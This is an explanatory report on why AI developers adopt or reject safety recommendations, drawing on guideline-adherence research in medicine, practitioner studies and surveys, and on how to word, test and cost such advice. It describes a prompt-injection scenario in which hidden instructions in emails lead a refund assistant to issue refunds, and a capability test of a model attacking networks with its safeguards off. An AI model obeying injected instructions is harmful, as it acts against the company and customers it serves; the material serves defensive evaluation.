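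Developers can also fail to use what they know a few minutes after talking about it. In *From Preventive to Reactive*, researchers interviewed developers about security before the coding sessions. None of the 14 who went on to write code mentioned security in their first request to the AI assistant (the number is given as 12 in one passage), although some had just described the weaknesses that mattered for the task. The artificial setting may explain part of this, since one developer was happy with the code he got but said he wouldn't have been in his real job. The interview, however, should have made developers more likely to mention security by reminding them of it.

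Medicine has far more evidence on whether giving people information changes what they do. Giguère, Zomahoun and colleagues, in *Printed educational materials*, concluded that printed materials used alone may slightly improve health professionals' practice. *What is the effectiveness of printed educational materials*, a review of 40 studies in primary care, found no significant effect on doctors' behaviour in its pooled results. Materials seem to work better when combined with other measures. In *Promoting professional behaviour change in healthcare*, 11 of 15 studies of such combinations found better practice, although it is hard to say how much the materials contributed.

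Doctors can also receive audit and feedback, in which somebody measures how often they follow recommended practice and shows them the result. *Audit and feedback* pooled 177 studies that compared the method with a control group. The median improvement in desired practice was 2.7 percentage points, and the weighted average was 6.2 points. Most of the programmes also included something else, usually education.

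McNamara and colleagues would almost certainly have missed an effect of that size, so it is safer to conclude that information alone does little than that it does nothing. Whether such a small effect matters depends on how often people make the decision. Three more correct decisions in every hundred are well worth having across millions of medical consultations, but a developer that makes ten release decisions a year would make one better decision about every three years.

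### Why doctors don't follow guidelines

*Why Don't Physicians Follow Clinical Practice Guidelines?* (Cabana, Rand and colleagues, 1999) gives the best-developed account of the gap between knowing what to do and doing it. It reviews 76 articles, containing 120 surveys and 293 questions about possible barriers, and sorts the barriers into seven kinds. The last column counts how often at least 10% of doctors reported the barrier.

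| Barrier | Meaning | Reported by at least 10% of doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of awareness | The doctor doesn't know that the guideline exists | 36 of 46 surveys |
| Lack of familiarity | The doctor knows of it but not what it recommends | 28 of 31 surveys |
| Lack of agreement | The doctor thinks this guideline is wrong or doesn't apply | 29 of 47 questions |
| Lack of self-efficacy | The doctor doubts their own ability to do it | 15 of 19 surveys |
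| Lack of outcome expectancy | The doctor doubts that it will help | 7 of 8 surveys |
| Inertia | Habit, or no motivation to change | 14 of 14 surveys |
| External barriers | Patients, time, money, staff, or an awkward guideline | 66 of 85 questions |

The rows show problems at every step, but they don't rank the barriers, because the surveys covered different guidelines and 10% is a low threshold. Cabana and colleagues call the right knowledge and attitudes "necessary but not sufficient", since a well-trained doctor who agrees with the advice may still have no time to follow it. Researchers still use this framework, for example in *Factors associated with clinician adherence to guidelines for postpartum care*.

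Doubts about whether a measure helps are especially relevant to AI. Advice from a doctor may raise the share of smokers who quit from 3% to 5%. This is very valuable across a population, but it means only one extra quitter for every 50 smokers advised, and the doctor can't tell which one it was. An engineer who tests models for a rare and serious failure is in the same position, because they see the work every week but can't see the accidents it prevents.

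Doctors also disagreed more with guidelines in general than with specific ones. At least 10% objected on 41 of 43 questions about guidelines in general, compared with 29 of 47 about specific guidelines. So an adviser who hears that engineers hate safety rules should still ask them about the rule in question.

The mix of barriers differs between recommendations, even within one guideline. In focus groups for *Why don't physicians adhere to guideline recommendations in practice?* (Lugtenberg, Zegers-van Schaick and colleagues, 2009), 30 Dutch family doctors discussed 56 recommendations. They raised some disagreement with 68% of the recommendations, organisational and other practical obstacles for 52%, and a lack of knowledge for 46%. In the later Dutch survey, *Perceived barriers to guideline adherence*, an average of only 9% of doctors per recommendation named lack of awareness or familiarity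 as a barrier, while 22% said the advice generally didn't apply. Lack of time averaged 13% but ranged from under 1% to over 50% depending on the recommendation, so it explains poor adherence to only some of them.

Some of this doesn't carry over to AI:

- **Who decides.** A doctor can often follow a guideline on their own authority. An engineer usually can't delay a model's release, so obstacles outside the individual probably matter more in AI.
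- **Patients.** Dutch doctors cited patients' wishes, abilities or behaviour as a barrier for 40% of the recommendations. AI developers have customers who may object to a safeguard, but the people at risk may be strangers who never deal with the company.
- **Professional training.** The Dutch college of family doctors writes the guidelines, and continuing education earns accreditation only if it follows them. AI developers have nothing comparable, so an adviser can't assume that they have even heard of a recommendation.
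- **Evidence.** Clinical guidelines draw on trials with patients. Much AI safety advice rests on expert judgement, which gives a developer better grounds for doubting it.

### How safety work loses out

More than 120 of the 161 papers that Deng and colleagues reviewed describe responsible AI work as a lower priority for companies than other AI development. More than 120 of the 161 also report missing expertise, so at least 81 must report both problems. An adviser unsure whether a team lacks skill or support should therefore expect it to lack both.

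Staffing accounts for much of this. Companies tend to assign software engineers and data scientists to the core model first, which leaves few technical staff for fairness tests and similar work. Even managers in charge of responsible AI often spend their hiring budget on product development. People who do the safety work take on tasks outside their role, and many burn out. Others see this and choose projects with better resources. Poor support can therefore leave a company short of knowledge, because people who have learned the skills stop using them. Training more people won't help for long if they leave for the same reasons.

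The model or product team often sets the schedule, so safety staff may get the system with only enough time left for a superficial check. In studies from 2024 and 2025, practitioners said that they could have done deeper analyses of bias with more time. Leaders frequently resist requests for a delay or more money. The company may believe that it has adopted the measure, even though the check is too superficial to reduce risk much.

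Startups find it harder than large companies to act on what they know. In a 2021 study by Crockett and colleagues, people at small firms recognised that they should check their models for bias, but the pressure to survive left them little capacity to do so.

Most of this evidence comes from interviews with practitioners, who have an obvious reason to blame their managers rather than their own skills. Executives might say the proposals were poor. Still, studies from 2019 to 2025 reported the same complaint, and support seems to make a difference. Some companies have made good documentation part of employees' performance targets, and those employees have kept doing it even though it is laborious. Some developers now test for fairness routinely, particularly where their employer supports learning and using the tools.

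Practitioners try to win over their leaders by pointing to customer demand, coming regulation or long-term profit. Pointing to customer demand can work well, and at some companies, work on explaining a model's decisions gained support once customers visibly wanted it. Appealing to profit is riskier. Many practitioners found that it led to superficial compliance, and some companies adopted fairness tools mainly for publicity.

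### When a team is right to refuse

A team may also refuse a recommendation because it knows more than the adviser. The Dutch doctors said 57% of the recommendations didn't apply in some situations, often because a patient had several illnesses. Trials often exclude such patients, so a doctor who departs from the guideline may be giving them better care.

Suppose an adviser tells the team with the email assistant to install a filter that blocks any message containing instructions. The team refuses, because nearly every honest refund request contains an instruction too. The adviser then suggests a better one that catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags only 2% of honest emails. The company gets 10,000 emails a day, and about one is an attack, so staff would have to read about 200 honest emails a day to catch it. The team would rather require human approval for any refund above $50, which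 would also limit the damage from attacks the filter misses.

If the adviser thinks this refusal comes from ignorance and arranges a course on prompt injection, the course will give the team even better arguments against the filter. Knowing more should make a team more likely to adopt good advice and less likely to adopt bad advice, so the adoption rate alone is a poor measure of what a team has learned.

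Advisers often know too little about developers' work, which is part of the problem. In more than 100 of the papers that Deng and colleagues reviewed, tools and guidance were too abstract for that work. Standard fairness software, for instance, was designed for models that sort cases into categories, and it gives little help to someone judging whether a chatbot's tone is manipulative.

Expertise also makes people better at defending a bad decision. As Kroll and colleagues recount, Boeing argued to regulators that a new subsystem in its 737 MAX-8 was safe because it had worked well in a military tanker, which sounds like an expert judgment that outsiders should defer to. But the MAX-8's version differed in important ways that pilots didn't learn about, and a series of fatal accidents followed.

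An adviser without the technical background to settle the argument can still ask the team to describe a specific case in which the advice would fail, what the team does about the same risk instead, and what result would change its mind. A team with good reasons can usually answer all of this in one meeting. The adviser should then ask someone outside the team who understands the alternative to review it, because the Boeing argument would also have sounded reasonable in a meeting.

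### Whether culture has to change first

Some people conclude that developers' safety culture, their shared habits and norms about risk, has to change before recommendations can do much good. If a company doesn't care about safety, its audits and checklists become formalities. Outside AI, Silicon Valley Bank had a routine safety measure and knew about its risk, but neither helped. Its risk department ran a stress test that showed the bank was vulnerable to rising interest rates, then responded by changing the model's assumptions. About two and a half years later, rising rates helped cause the run that destroyed the bank.

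Cases like this show that a bad culture can stop a good safety measure from working, but not how often this happens, because Kroll and colleagues chose cases that ended in disaster. Their analysis doesn't include companies that were just as hurried and hostile to bad news but had no accident.

A safety culture is also very hard to create deliberately. Kroll and colleagues warn against treating it as something a company can install like an operating system. For example, a company might appoint a critic to question every launch, but experiments with teams have found that an appointed devil's advocate has little effect when the dissent isn't sincere or the others treat it as a formality.

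Building a safety culture in AI has its own difficulties. Pilots and nurses see accidents, and a pilot may die in one. Many of the worst AI risks are rare or have not yet occurred, and the harm would fall mostly on people outside the company, so developers get few reminders of them. Other industries maintain their safety culture with drills and checklists for familiar dangers, but nobody knows what a drill for some AI risks should look like. People in the field also disagree about which risks are real, which makes it hard to build shared norms.

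A company's culture doesn't always have to change before the company adopts a measure. Cabana and colleagues point out that behaviour can change even if knowledge and attitudes don't, though they think such changes are probably less lasting. Fairness testing became routine at some companies through employers' support and better tools, with no sign that the whole company had to change first. But a company can also set up committees and procedures without changing its decisions. Deng and colleagues cite research on US employers that did this in response to anti-discrimination law. Culture therefore probably matters more for whether people carry out a measure well than for whether it becomes company policy or routine.

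An adviser who can't change a company's culture can still ask for a rule, agreed before testing starts, that states which result will stop a release and who decides. Kroll and colleagues think such a rule makes the difference between being allowed to raise a concern and being able to prevent an accident, because without it people reargue the decision each time as the deadline approaches. Written promises about speaking up don't replace such a rule. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gives xAI's framework 75% for its speak-up culture, based on anonymous reporting and whistleblower protection. These commitments are useful, but the score reflects only what the company wrote down, and neither commitment lets an employee stop a release.

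### Finding the real reason for a refusal

The reason people give for not following advice isn't always the one that stops them. *Predicting physician guideline compliance* compared what doctors said about following guidelines with their patients' charts. The doctors reported 65% compliance, while the charts showed 54%. Doctors who perceived more barriers also reported lower compliance, but perceived barriers had no significant link to compliance in the charts. This is a single study, and the doctors may have described the barriers honestly but misjudged how much they mattered.

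Advisers can also mislead themselves by asking about only one kind of obstacle. For example, an adviser who sells training and asks only about training will usually conclude that the team needs it. In Cabana and colleagues' review, 70 of the 120 surveys covered only one kind of obstacle.

The best way to test a team's stated reason for refusing a recommendation is to remove the obstacle, or offer to, and see whether the answer changes. If a team says it has no time for a test and still refuses when somebody else offers to run it, time wasn't the only reason. Asking about one recommendation at a time helps. Teams often have several reasons, so the adviser should expect a second obstacle to appear once the first is gone. Before paying for months of training, it is worth asking the executive in charge whether the company would adopt the measure if the team were already trained.

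| What the team says | Signs that this is the real reason | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| "We didn't know about this." | Nobody mentions the risk when the adviser asks what could go wrong, but people bring it up themselves after a demonstration | Training, starting with a demonstration on their own product |
| "We don't know how to do it." | They fail a practical task even with plenty of time | Training, or a tool that takes less skill |
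| "It wouldn't help." | They can name a result that would change their mind, and they agree to a small trial | Evidence, preferably from their own product |
| "It doesn't fit our product." | They can show a case where it fails and explain what they do about the risk instead | The recommendation |
| "It isn't our decision." | The person who could approve it has said no, or nobody knows who that person is | Authority: take the request to someone who can approve it, and get a named person the power to act |
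| "We don't have time." | They accept when somebody else offers to do the work, and they have also dropped optional work unrelated to safety | A tool that saves time, or authority: a manager who will move a deadline |
| "We've always done it another way." | They have no objection to the measure and keep to it once their software reminds them | A tool, such as a reminder or a default setting in the release process |
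| "We already do it." | They can produce the latest result and say what they fixed because of it | The recommendation: drop it, or ask only for the part that is missing |

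## Writing a recommendation that fits developers' work and testing it with them

When a team rejects a recommendation because it doesn't fit the product, the adviser has to rewrite it. Advice can also fail when engineers agree with it but can't tell what to do differently.

### Evidence on wording and fit

Medicine has the clearest figures on wording. *Attributes of clinical guidelines that influence use of guidelines in general practice* (Grol, Dalhuijsen and colleagues, 1998) compared 12,880 decisions by 61 Dutch family doctors with 47 recommendations from national guidelines. The doctors followed clear recommendations in 67% of decisions and vague ones in 36%. They followed recommendations that required a change of routine in 44% of decisions, and the others in 67%. Controversy mattered about as much as vagueness, with controversial recommendations followed in 35% of decisions and the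 rest in 68%. Research evidence mattered less. Doctors followed recommendations in 71% of decisions when evidence supported them and 57% when it did not.

This study did not test whether more doctors would follow a vague recommendation if it were rewritten clearly. A recommendation may be vague because the experts who wrote it disagreed, or because the decision is hard, and doctors might ignore such advice however well it is worded. Clearer wording would therefore probably close only part of the 31-point gap, but it is one of the few things an adviser fully controls.

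Research on AI developers points the same way, though it lacks comparable figures. Deng and colleagues found complaints about abstract guidance in 100-odd papers. One of these, a 2024 survey by Bughin of more than 1,000 senior executives in the US and Europe, found that companies struggled to apply the guidelines big technology firms publish, largely because the guidelines didn't match particular stages of development. Practitioners in other recent studies had the same trouble with their own company's policies, so people writing recommendations inside a company can make the same mistake.

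Most responsible AI tools evaluate a finished model's outputs, but practitioners also wanted help earlier, with labelling data, exploring it and choosing the model's features. A rule that works in one industry can be unrealistic in another. For example, a lender may be unable to compare its model's errors across ethnic groups because the law restricts what it may ask customers about their ethnicity.

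Practitioners can fix some of the poor fit themselves. Early studies found that fairness checklists were rarely used in daily work, but in 2024 Madaio and colleagues found data scientists and product managers rewriting the items and building them into the tools they already used. Employers also cared more about fairness by then, so the rewriting doesn't fully explain the change.

### The five parts of a usable recommendation

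A usable recommendation specifies what to do, at which stage of development, who is responsible, what event triggers the work, and what record will show that it was done. "Test the model thoroughly before release" covers at most part of one of these. Few people would object to it, but a company could claim to have followed it after asking its model twenty questions on the morning of the launch.

If a recommendation asks a frontier developer to "test" a model it is about to finish, the first problem is that "test" could refer to almost anything. The industry has a more specific term, "frontier capability assessment". Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* describes procedures for finding out whether a model has abilities that could endanger the public, such as helping people make biological weapons or carry out advanced cyberattacks. Using this term will lead to fewer arguments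 about what counts as a test, but the writer still has to pick one danger, because the term covers several that need different tests.

For cyberattacks, the action could be to have the model attack 30 simulated company networks, ten times each, with its safeguards off. The safeguards should be off because the developer needs to know what an attacker could do after getting around the model's refusals. Repeated attempts are needed because success is partly luck. If the model breaks into a particular network in one attempt out of ten on average, a single attempt will miss that ability 90% of the time, while ten attempts will miss it about 35% of the time (0.9^10).

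A recommendation that applies "before release" leaves unclear whether the company's own staff may use the model first, as some frontier companies allow. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), a post by the UK AI Security Institute, points out that risks now emerge earlier, during development. It is therefore better to specify "before anyone outside the training team can use the model". The developer will like this less, since its engineers want the new model for their own work.

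The vague version also assigns the work to nobody. Advice often goes to whoever has "ethics" or "safety" in their title, and that person may have little power. Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025), in *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, asked 130 AI practitioners who decides which outsiders and colleagues to involve in a project. The most common answer was the developer team (44%), followed by top executives and the legal team (35% each). Only 14% named an ethics owner. The head of model evaluation could run the hacking test, and the chief security officer could decide what happens next if they can withhold a model from staff. If they can't, the recommendation should name someone who can.

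The recommendation also needs to specify what triggers the test. "Every new model" is clear enough, but it leaves open whether updates to existing models need the full test. When Schuett and colleagues (2023) surveyed experts for *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, 13.7% disagreed that companies should treat updates similarly to new models, one of the highest levels of disagreement in the survey. A compromise is to run a quick automatic hacking test on every update and the full test only when the score rises by 10% or more.

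Engineers have to compare each update with the last version that went through the full test. If they compare it with the previous update instead, five updates that each raise the score by 4% will never trigger the full test, although together they raise it by about 22%.

The recommendation also needs a trigger, a result that stops the model from going further. Developers are used to this idea. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) notes that every policy covered in its original 2024 edition used capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the company has to act. Here the threshold could be three networks out of 30, though the team should check that number against what its current models can do.

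The last part is the evidence that the company tested the model. A claim in a launch announcement is weak evidence because it takes no effort to write. The logs from the test are much better, and the test produces them anyway. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) describes the tradeoffs in deciding who sees them. Auditors with access to technical information can do a better job, but each extra person with access is a security risk, and frequent audits slow down the development and safety teams. An internal auditor could therefore keep the full logs, and outsiders could get a summary.

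The whole recommendation now reads:

> Before anyone outside the training team can use a new model, the head of model evaluation has it attack 30 simulated company networks, ten times each, with its safeguards off. The same rule applies to any update that scores at least 10% higher on the quick hacking test than the last fully tested version. If the model breaks into three or more networks, nobody else gets access until the chief security officer has set the conditions for access in writing. The internal auditor keeps the logs and the decision.

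This version is much longer than the original and covers only one danger, so the company would need similar paragraphs for biological weapons and anything else it should test. But people can now raise useful objections. For example, an engineer can say that 30 networks are too few, or that the chief security officer usually hears about new models a week late.

The same vague sentence would turn into something quite different for the company whose assistant reads customers' email and issues refunds:

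| Part | What "test the model thoroughly before release" leaves open | Version for the refund assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Which danger, and how many attempts | Send a copy of the assistant 50 emails with hidden instructions and count the refunds it issues |
| Stage | Whether some people may use it first | After engineers finish a change and before any customer gets it |
| Person | Who does it | An engineer who has passed a practical test on prompt injection |
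| Trigger | Whether updates count | Any change to what the assistant reads or may do, and any new version of the underlying model |
| Evidence | Everything | The release software stores the 50 results and blocks the change without them |

Precise advice has its own problems. The 30 networks will become too easy as models improve, and a team under pressure may run only those 30 and ignore an obvious danger they don't cover. It helps to state the purpose ("to find out whether the model could help someone break into a company") and a date for reviewing the test. A team that knows the purpose can also propose a better way to achieve it.

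### Writing it with developers

An adviser can avoid some of these mistakes by writing the recommendation with the people who would carry it out, which researchers call co-design. This can reveal habits and obstacles that practitioners know about but wouldn't think to mention in an interview.

Few researchers have written recommendations to fit developers' work and tested them with developers. Most of the 161 papers reviewed by Deng and colleagues call for advice that fits particular products, industries or stages of development, but only 19 propose any. Researchers designed many of these proposals with practitioners. Wang and colleagues worked with ten practitioners on Farsight, a tool that helps people spot possible harms while building an early prototype. Bogucka and colleagues worked with developers and compliance specialists to design a template for assessing an AI system's impact. The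 template won praise for matching the EU's AI Act while being usable in existing development work.

Praise from people who took part in a design project is weak evidence that others will use the result. The participants volunteered, had time to take part, and may well like something they helped to make. Researchers also often evaluate their tools without the deadlines and competing tasks that a team would face. Co-design probably produces more practical advice, but a team that had no part in it should try the advice before anyone concludes that it fits developers' work.

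Fitting advice to existing work can also go too far. Developers already seem to follow the recommendation to involve stakeholders (users, affected people and others with an interest in a system) while building a system. Kallina and colleagues read 56 guidance documents from 29 organisations outside the private sector to find out what this involvement was supposed to achieve. In the documents of 26 organisations, one aim was to shift some of the power over AI systems to the people they affect. The researchers then surveyed 130 practitioners, each about one system, and interviewed ten of them.

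The practitioners involved stakeholders mostly to make products that customers would want. Asked why, 58% chose understanding stakeholders' needs, 48% chose making the product easier to use, and 11% chose giving a say to the people affected. Although 28% said their system affected the general public, only 4% involved the public. Similarly, 32% said it affected people who don't use it, but 11% involved them. The most common methods were prototype and usability testing, which usually happen after managers have decided what the product is for. None of the ten interviewees had worked out a system's purpose together with its users or other affected people.

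Eight of the ten said that what they learned from stakeholders could conflict with their company's commercial interests. One had found serious risks to a vulnerable group, but the managers cared only about the possible bad press.

The sample was small and loosely screened. Kallina and colleagues recruited 99 of the 130 participants through a platform that pays people to take surveys. It had no filter for AI practitioners, so they relied on people's own statements about their experience. The interviewees probably cared more about stakeholders than most practitioners do, which makes the result more striking.

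Most of these companies could easily adopt a recommendation to "involve stakeholders", because a usability test would satisfy it. To get them to do anything new, the adviser has to specify what they should do beyond that. For example, the recommendation could say that before managers settle what the product is for, the product manager interviews ten people who will be affected by it but won't use it, and records what changed as a result. Fewer companies will find this practical, since such people bring in no revenue. But the easiest way to get a high adoption rate is to recommend what developers already do, so an adviser should check what each draft would make the team do differently.

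### Trying out a draft

The quickest way to test a draft recommendation is to apply it to the developer's last three releases. For the hacking test, the adviser and the team would work out which updates would have triggered it, who would have run it, what that person was busy with that week, and how much longer staff would have waited for the model. This takes an afternoon and relies mostly on facts. It can also show that a trigger would have fired every week or never.

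The adviser can also give the draft to two engineers separately and ask each to describe the first thing they would do. If they describe different things, the wording is ambiguous, even if both thought it was clear. The next step is a trial on one real model or product. A survey is useful when many teams would have to follow the recommendation and the adviser can't meet with each one.

*What Should I Do?* (Choudhuri, Moussaoui and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest recent example of drafting guidelines from developers' accounts and then testing them on other developers. Its guidelines cover how software developers should use AI tools in their work, such as when to let AI change code, but the same method would work for recommendations about the safety of frontier models.

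In 2025 the researchers invited 8,000 Microsoft developers to a survey and got 860 valid responses. Among other things, they asked where developers wanted AI to play the biggest role in their work, and what they did not want AI to handle and why. The answers led to 105 guidelines for particular tasks, which the researchers merged into 29 for five kinds of work, such as development or quality control, and six for all kinds.

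The researchers then tested the wording in two rounds. First, 12 experienced developers and five researchers from outside the team read the guidelines. In response to their comments, the team made small changes to the wording and gave each guideline an example that readers could open. Then 25 developers tried the survey. They found its five-point scale tiring, so the team replaced it with "yes", "no" and "unsure", which also forced a clearer decision.

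In August and September 2026, a year after the first survey, 258 other developers rated the guidelines, 217 at Microsoft (including its subsidiary GitHub) and 41 at the drug company Pfizer. They said whether each guideline was clearly worded, whether it applied to their work and whether they wanted to adopt it. Across all the guidelines, 92% of the answers on clarity were yes, as were 91% on relevance and 89% on adoption. These figures exclude "unsure" answers, which made up 6% of all ratings.

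The delay was deliberate. AI tools changed a lot in the meantime, so guidelines tied to the tools of 2025 would probably have been rated poorly. The good ratings suggest that the researchers had found things that change slowly. However, different people answered each time, so the study can't show whether anyone's opinion changed.

Asking the three questions separately is useful because developers may answer them differently. For example, 95% found a guideline on labelling AI contributions relevant, but only 81% wanted to adopt it. Some developers feared that labels would let people blame AI for code they should answer for themselves. Rewording the guideline would not resolve this disagreement about whether labelling works.

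The pattern was reversed for another guideline, on limiting AI's access to personal and other sensitive data, which 67% said applied to their work but 79% wanted to adopt. Differences in who answered "unsure" may explain some of this gap. But some people probably said yes to adopting a measure they would never have to carry out because it sounded right.

Five of the guidelines prohibit something, such as letting AI change critical infrastructure on its own or certify the quality of its own output. Between 83% and 86% of developers wanted to adopt each of these. Most of the guidelines on development instead tell people to use AI for something and to demand certain safeguards from it, and support for these was higher still, at 88% to 98%. The lowest figure for any guideline was 61%, for limiting AI's role in mentoring. Safety recommendations usually restrict something, so the 89% average is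 probably too optimistic a guide to how developers would rate them.

An optional question asking developers how they would use a guideline may have been the most useful one for an adviser, because it let them suggest improvements that a yes-or-no answer would not have revealed. For example, one developer wanted human approval of AI's changes to be enforced by "actual governance tools (hooks, vs prompts)", meaning software that blocks a change until a person approves it, rather than a written instruction that the AI might not follow.

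### What a favourable percentage means

Imagine that an adviser emails a draft recommendation to 500 developers at a company, 40 reply, and 36 of them say they would adopt it. That is 90% in favour, but with so few replies the figure could be some way off by chance. The Wilson interval gives a reasonable range. With p for the share in favour (0.9), n for the number of replies (40) and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, it is:

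(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

The Wilson interval is (0.948 ± 0.105) ÷ 1.096, or about 77% to 96%. A simpler textbook formula, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), would give 81% to 99%. But if all 40 out of 40 were in favour, the simpler formula would give 100% to 100%, which wrongly implies there is no uncertainty. The Wilson interval would be 91% to 100%. Choudhuri and colleagues calculated Wilson intervals for each of their guidelines.

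The range from 77% to 96% is correct only if the 40 developers who replied are like a random draw from the 500. The other 460, or 92%, didn't reply. Support among all 500 could be anywhere from 7% (36 developers), if all 460 oppose the recommendation, to over 99%, if they all favour it. The true figure is surely somewhere between, but people who answer a survey about safety may well care more about safety than those who don't.

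Real surveys have this problem too. Choudhuri and colleagues invited 4,000 developers at Microsoft in the second round and got 332 responses, or 8.3%. After they removed people who had rated nothing or answered implausibly fast, 217 remained, about 5% of those invited. They can't give a response rate for Pfizer, because managers passed the survey on within the company. Of the five companies they approached besides Microsoft, only Pfizer agreed to take part. A company that dislikes such questions can keep its whole staff out of the results.

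More replies of the same kind wouldn't help much. It is better to pick 20 of the silent developers at random and ask them directly. If ten of the 20 are in favour, the Wilson interval for the silent group is about 30% to 70%. Adding the 36 known supporters puts support among all 500 between 35% and 72%. This range is wide, but it shows that the original 90% was much too high.

Even a perfect survey would measure only what people say they want. Choudhuri and colleagues acknowledge that developers may have endorsed guidelines they wouldn't keep to in daily work. An adviser can make the answers somewhat more realistic by including a recommendation's drawbacks in the question. For example, fewer developers will say yes to "Would you adopt this test if it delayed your access to each new model by four days?" than to "Would you adopt this test?", but their answers will be better evidence of what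 they would do.

Developers may call a measure impractical because they would have to do the work, or approve of it because somebody else would. Engineers who write code, for example, might vote for a rule that a separate team must review every change. The adviser should record which respondents would have to do the work and look at their answers separately. If both groups call the measure impractical for the same reason, they are probably right. If only those who would do the work call it impractical, the adviser should ask them for details that somebody can check, such as the number of hours it would take or the deadline that would slip.

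### Asking outside experts

One reason to ask outside experts about safety measures is that they don't bear the cost of adopting them. Two surveys have collected such experts' views on long lists of measures, but neither provides much information about which ones are practical.

In spring 2023, Schuett and colleagues sent 92 experts up to 50 statements about what companies trying to build human-level AI should do. The 51 who replied came from universities, nonprofits, those companies and elsewhere. On average, 85.2% agreed with each statement and 4.6% disagreed. Almost everyone (98%) thought companies should assess risks before releasing a model, test it for dangerous capabilities, red-team it and let outsiders audit it. The least popular idea was to notify competitors before releasing a powerful model, but more experts agreed with it than disagreed.

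The survey by Schuett and colleagues was a useful early sign that people in the field broadly agreed on what to do. It is now dated, since many of the practices it covered later appeared in companies' own policies, and it couldn't have predicted how companies would carry them out. The researchers suspected that abstract wording had raised the level of agreement. The statements didn't say how or when to carry out each practice, so one expert could agree that companies should do something now and another that they should do it just before they build human-level AI. The survey also didn't ask for reasons. The median respondent finished in 11 minutes and the average one rated about 45 statements, which leaves roughly 15 seconds for each. That is enough time to decide whether outside audits sound like a good idea, but not to work out whether a particular company could fit one into its release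 schedule.

The survey also gives some indication of whether insiders reject measures that would burden them. Staff at the AI companies were less keen than the other experts on pausing development after finding dangerous capabilities (an average of 1.4 against 1.9, on a scale from −2 to 2) and on notifying the government before releasing a powerful model (0.5, against 1.5 for academics and 1.0 for people at nonprofits and think tanks). But they were keener on letting rival companies scrutinise one another, which would surely burden them too, and they agreed more with the survey's statements overall. With only 25 company staff in the sample, none of the differences on single statements was statistically significant. Self-interest may have influenced some answers, but it didn't make insiders hostile to safety measures in general.

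*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* came closer to asking about practicality, because experts could mark a measure as "not feasible". For each of the 27 measures, at least 91% of the 76 experts considered it feasible. But they were meant to choose "not feasible" only for measures that science and technology couldn't yet support. The experts also had to assume that the law required each measure, that the company carried it out well and that a competent regulator was watching.

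This was a sensible way to learn whether a measure would work if somebody did it properly. But the experts judged only whether the methods exist, which is part of being realistic, and didn't consider competitors, cost or the developer's own priorities. Some experts were also less confident in their written comments than the percentages suggest. 98% said outside audits before release were feasible, but some pointed out that auditors lack standard methods for evaluating models.

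Only six of the experts (7.9%) worked in industry, although industry made up 17.2% of the 303 people invited. The survey report acknowledges that it may lack industry's view of what is feasible.

An adviser should ask outside experts whether a measure would reduce the risk, and ask developers how long it would take, who could approve it and what they would drop to make room for it. Surveying both groups only on whether they agree with the measure doesn't use what each group knows best.

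### Developing best practice with companies

The UK AI Security Institute is trying to bring the two kinds of knowledge together. On 12 October 2026 it published its view of the technical practices that frontier developers most urgently need, and described how it would work with them and others to develop best practice. *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps* (Daws, 2026) reports that this guidance deals with gaps that appear while companies train and evaluate their models. The prime minister had committed the UK, in a speech on 22 September, to working towards principles and standards for developing the most capable AI systems securely and with appropriate transparency.

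AISI said it wanted to contribute what it had learned from three years of testing models to an industry-wide effort, not to impose requirements on frontier developers. The resulting practices could later inform formal technical standards. In 2023, Schuett and colleagues described a similar process in which companies try out different measures, the better ones become best practice, standards bodies write them down as standards, and legislators turn the standards into law. They added that these steps often happen at the same time.

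Governments are doing similar work together. In July 2026, a network of institutes from nine countries and the European Union completed its first best-practice guidance on evaluating AI systems, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The institutes met in Seoul with people from industry and civil society to discuss current and future practices.

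AISI has good reason to work this way, because developers know where a test would fit into training and what it would delay, while AISI knows what its own tests have found across several companies' models. It also has little choice, since, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, it has no legal power to make companies share their models and relies on their goodwill. Cooperation has achieved something, since they credit AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in frontier models before release, but they also think its access to unreleased models is under threat.

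A company that dislikes a proposed practice can argue that it is impractical, and AISI may find it hard to insist if it needs the company's next model for testing. The prospect of formal standards gives companies a reason to take part, because they can influence rules that may later bind them, but also a reason to keep the practices undemanding. Companies may still act in good faith, since they will often be right about what is impractical, and AISI's staff know enough to challenge them when they aren't.

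Outsiders could judge the result more easily if AISI published the proposals that developers rejected and their reasons for rejecting them. They could also compare the finished practices with what each participating company was doing in October 2026. If every company already did everything on the list, the process would only have documented what the industry was already doing.

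## Estimating what a recommendation costs the developer

When a company calls a practice impractical, it usually means that the practice costs too much. To judge that claim, an adviser needs to estimate the cost before the company decides. The company holds most of the figures, so the adviser has to know which ones to ask for and how the answers can mislead.

### What to count

Computing is the easiest cost to measure, because a company can run its model with and without a safeguard and compare the computing power used. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports this comparison for Claude, Anthropic's family of models. The safeguard was a set of classifiers, smaller AI systems that read users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous content, such as help with making chemical weapons. They added 23.7% to the computing needed to answer. In June 2026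 Anthropic charged $50 for every million tokens (short pieces of text) that its most capable public model wrote. Passing on an overhead of that size would have raised the price to about $62. The same classifiers would add a smaller percentage to a larger model, which needs more computing to begin with, so the percentage may differ at another company.

A delay is measured from the day the developer would otherwise have released the model. A four-day test may cause no delay if it runs while other people finish the documentation. Developers can also sometimes avoid a delay by accepting a different drawback. Anthropic launched its Claude Fable 5 model in June 2026 with a filter that blocked almost all biology queries, including harmless ones. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), holding the model back until the filter was more precise would have taken weeks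 or months. An adviser who counted both the delay and the blocked queries would overstate the burden on the company, since it only had to accept one of them.

Staff hours are easy to count, but their effect on the developer also depends on who works them. In the earlier example of the email assistant, engineers spent 30 hours a month reviewing changes. That is about 1% of the working time of a team of 20, but 3% for each of the six people who can do the reviews. If one of them is also the only person who can repair the payment system, the most serious effect may be a delay in repairing it.

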